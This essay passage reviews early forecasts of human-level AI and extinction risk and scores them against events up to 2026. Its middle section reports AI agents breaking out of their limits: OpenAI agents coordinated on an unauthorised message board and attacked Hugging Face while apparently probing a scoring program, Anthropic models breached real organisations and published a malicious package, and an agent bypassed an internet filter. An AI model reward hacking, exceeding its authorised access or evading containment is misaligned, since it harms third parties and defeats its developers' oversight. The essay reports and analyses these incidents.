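| An arms race once the mainstream worried | A race from late 2022, before the worry spread | Partly right | *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* |
| Human-level AI, mode 2025 and mean 2028 | Depends on the definition | Open | The Decoder |

### Has human-level AI arrived?

Legg said in 2011 that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games and carry its understanding from one to another. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, using unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9%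 with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

The organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. Most of its tasks are software tasks with a clear measure of success.

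AI agents do less well on tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

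With evidence this mixed, the answer depends on what "human level" means.

| Definition | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Learns a wide range of unfamiliar games (Legg's 2011 sign that AGI was close) | Largely |
| Handles the cognitive tasks most people typically do (Legg's "minimal AGI") | Disputed |
| Carries out most human professions as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom) | No |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than workers (Grace and colleagues) | No |
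| Covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories (Legg's "full AGI") | No |

The third and fourth definitions have not been met, partly because many jobs involve physical work, which robots still do badly. For purely mental work, the dispute is mostly about reliability. Someone who judges a system by its good attempts may think minimal AGI has arrived, but anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised for a month will disagree.

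Legg did not think AGI had arrived in 2025. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates to December of that year, he said he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, or between about 2030 and 2034. His old forecast may still come true on time if it meant matching an ordinary person, but he now expects it to be late if it meant matching the best people.

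Legg's most likely single year for human-level AI has therefore passed, but this counts only slightly against his forecast. His log-normal distribution of December 2011 gave about a 43% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2025, so he considered it slightly more likely than not to take longer.

People often praise Legg for keeping to the same date. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* reported in 2023 that he still gave 50-50 odds by 2028, and he repeated them to Fry. But a forecast has to change as years go by without the event. The 2011 distribution gave about a 64% chance by the end of 2028, so for someone who had kept to it and had seen no AGI by the end of 2025, the remaining chance was

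(0.636 − 0.431) ÷ (1 − 0.431) ≈ 0.36

The same calculation for October 2023 gives about 51%, so Legg's estimate that year matched what his old distribution implied. His estimate was still 50% in December 2025, which was a noticeably bolder claim by then. Presumably the progress in between had made him more confident.

### The forecast nobody can score

There is no such table for the existential-risk half of the joint claim, because nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction. A correct forecast could never be scored, since no one would survive to do it. Legg's estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" was for the year or so after human-level AI, assuming someone had built it badly, and that period has either not begun or only just begun.

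Even a safe year would do little to show that the people who worried were wrong. If the true risk was 5%, humanity had a 95% chance of surviving, and if it was 50%, a 50% chance. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should afterwards favour the lower one by 95 to 50, or about two to one.

Parts of the argument for danger are easier to check, and in 2026 some of them came true on a small scale. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.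 OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. Some of these tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

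The Hugging Face attack resembles the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated ten years earlier with a cleaning robot. The agents were trying to earn a score and used another company's computers to do it. This fits Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument that an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to do harm. Both incidents also count against Amodei's hope in 2013 that people would notice such behaviour in time, since the developers found out only afterwards.

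There is some evidence that the problem grows with ability, though it comes from a comparison of only two models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in September 2026.

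None of this shows that AI systems want to survive or take power. The developers had asked these agents to hack something, so an attack on the wrong target is less surprising than it would be from a system asked to book flights. Ordinary mistakes in setting up the tests also contributed. The victims recovered, and people stopped the agents once they knew about them, whereas the argument for extinction depends on a machine that people cannot stop.

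In response, OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools.

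These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition prevents any company from stopping. Karnofsky had expected developers to take precautions, and they took some. But the pauses were voluntary and came after the accidents, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between the first pause and the last. They do not show what a company would do if stopping meant falling behind. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Krueger's fear that competition would push people past the point of caution is therefore still plausible.

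### Who changed their minds?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then share everything they learned by combining their weights, while people can pass on what they know only slowly, through language. He had come to think that this might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

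Hinton changed his mind more about when AI would arrive than about whether people could control it. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he did not expect AI before 2070, so the problem could seem like one for later generations.

Yoshua Bengio's views changed more. In 2015 he had publicly played down the danger. After spending time with ChatGPT, he wrote in 2023 that human-level AI might be only five to twenty years away, and that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. This somewhat supports Krueger's suspicion that researchers had not wanted to hear that their work might be harmful.

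In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Sutskever signed it too. Unlike the open letter of 2015, the statement explicitly mentioned extinction. But it gave no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

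Yann LeCun did not sign and has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and that a machine must be able to predict the results of its actions to plan properly. He also expects engineers to make AI safe while developing it, as they did with jet engines. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against his view of what language models can do, but he could reply that a game on a small grid is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

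The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, still denied in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. He thinks that networks trained on examples remain unreliable in situations unlike their training, and that AGI will also need the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. But he does see some dangers in AI, and in March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He worries mostly about what people will do with unreliable systems, a danger that doesn't require superintelligence.

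Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is some evidence for the early predictions, because both had good reasons to resist the conclusion. It is not independent confirmation, since both were reacting to the same few language models. LeCun disagrees, though he has seen the same models and knows the technology just as well, so the evidence is clearly not conclusive.

### Foresight or luck?

Branwen argued in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg was wrong about important things. In his view, Legg's confidence came half from projections of computing power and half from enthusiasm about discoveries in neuroscience. DeepMind was supposed to keep up with the hardware and combine modules inspired by the brain. The field has since forgotten or abandoned most of that research, and the transformer owes very little to neuroscience.

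In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg expected machine learning to supply "hierarchical temporal generative models", meaning layered networks that model how data unfolds over time, so he did not rely on neuroscientists to explain the cortex. A language model, which learns to predict the next word, fits that description well. The first large ones appeared by 2019, within the ten years he had allowed. Reinforcement learning, the other ingredient in his prediction, also became a standard part of training them. He was wrong about deep belief networks and about how much the brain would help with the design.

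A bigger problem with Legg's hardware argument is that developers have used far more computing power than his estimate implied, because a network has to be trained before it can do anything. He thought that about 10¹⁶ operations a second would match a brain. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have a peak of around 10²¹, though they serve millions of users and train many models, so one human-level system would not need all of that. Companies got this computing power by spending much more on chips than he or Moravec had assumed. If human-level AI does arrive around 2028, it will be partly because this extra spending made up for his underestimate of the computing power needed.

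Other people used the same method and failed. In 1974 Moravec thought a machine with the brain's power was about ten years away, given enough effort, and in 1988 he expected one by 2010. Yudkowsky has explained what is wrong with such forecasts. Let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, and K(t) what researchers know by then about how to build intelligence. Let R be the computing power they would need to build AGI, which falls as their knowledge grows. AGI becomes possible when

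C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

A chart of computer speeds gives only C(t), the computing power available over time. The forecaster has to guess both how fast knowledge will grow and how much computing power it will save, and a bad guess about either is enough to make the predicted date wrong. Unlike most people who used the chart, Legg had reasons for his guess about knowledge, but he had chosen 2025 ten years before he published those reasons.

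For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and those current at the time looked much like older ones that had already failed. The forecast Legg made in 2009 was 16 years ahead, so it fits the pattern, but unlike the usual forecaster, he did not keep moving the date. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

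In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that the early researchers had been too optimistic, but that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained so many plain errors that he may well have been telling the truth.

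Many researchers were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The rest gave dates that had passed by 2022, so the most cautious group had the best record. A forecaster who knew this history in 2009 had good reason to add decades to Legg's date.

Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collected forecasts, because they were not a random sample. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection and may have found mostly the sort of people MIRI already knew. The same bias affects any list of early predictors of AI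 risk.

With enough forecasters, somebody will be right by chance. Suppose each of 65 people has a 5% chance of naming a date within a few years of the true one. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.96

Someone was therefore likely to name a date near 2028, and the fact that someone did shows little by itself. In a comment on Legg's 2009 post, a reader, Tim Tyler, pointed out that an estimate he had published in October 2008 agreed with Legg's "to the year". Hardly anyone mentions Tyler now. Legg is better known mainly because he later founded DeepMind.

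The people who were right about deep learning also made predictions that failed, so quoting only their successful forecasts makes them look like better judges than they were. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that by mid-2020 robotics should be completely solved and there should be convincing chatbots. ChatGPT came out more than two years after that deadline, and robots still struggle with ordinary housework. Musk gave DeepMind a better than 10% chance of building a "deep mind" by early 2019, but it did not build one by then.

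People who were partly right can also be overlooked in hindsight. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that machines might need a different kind of computer to recognise patterns or translate languages. No single component would have a simple job, and groups of components would work together, which is close to how a neural network operates. Two years later he wrote that research on simulated nerve networks had a long-range future, but that he did not expect spectacular results within "the next decade or two". Both predictions were right, but because he named no date for human-level AI and gave no warning about it, he rarely appears in histories of who predicted it.
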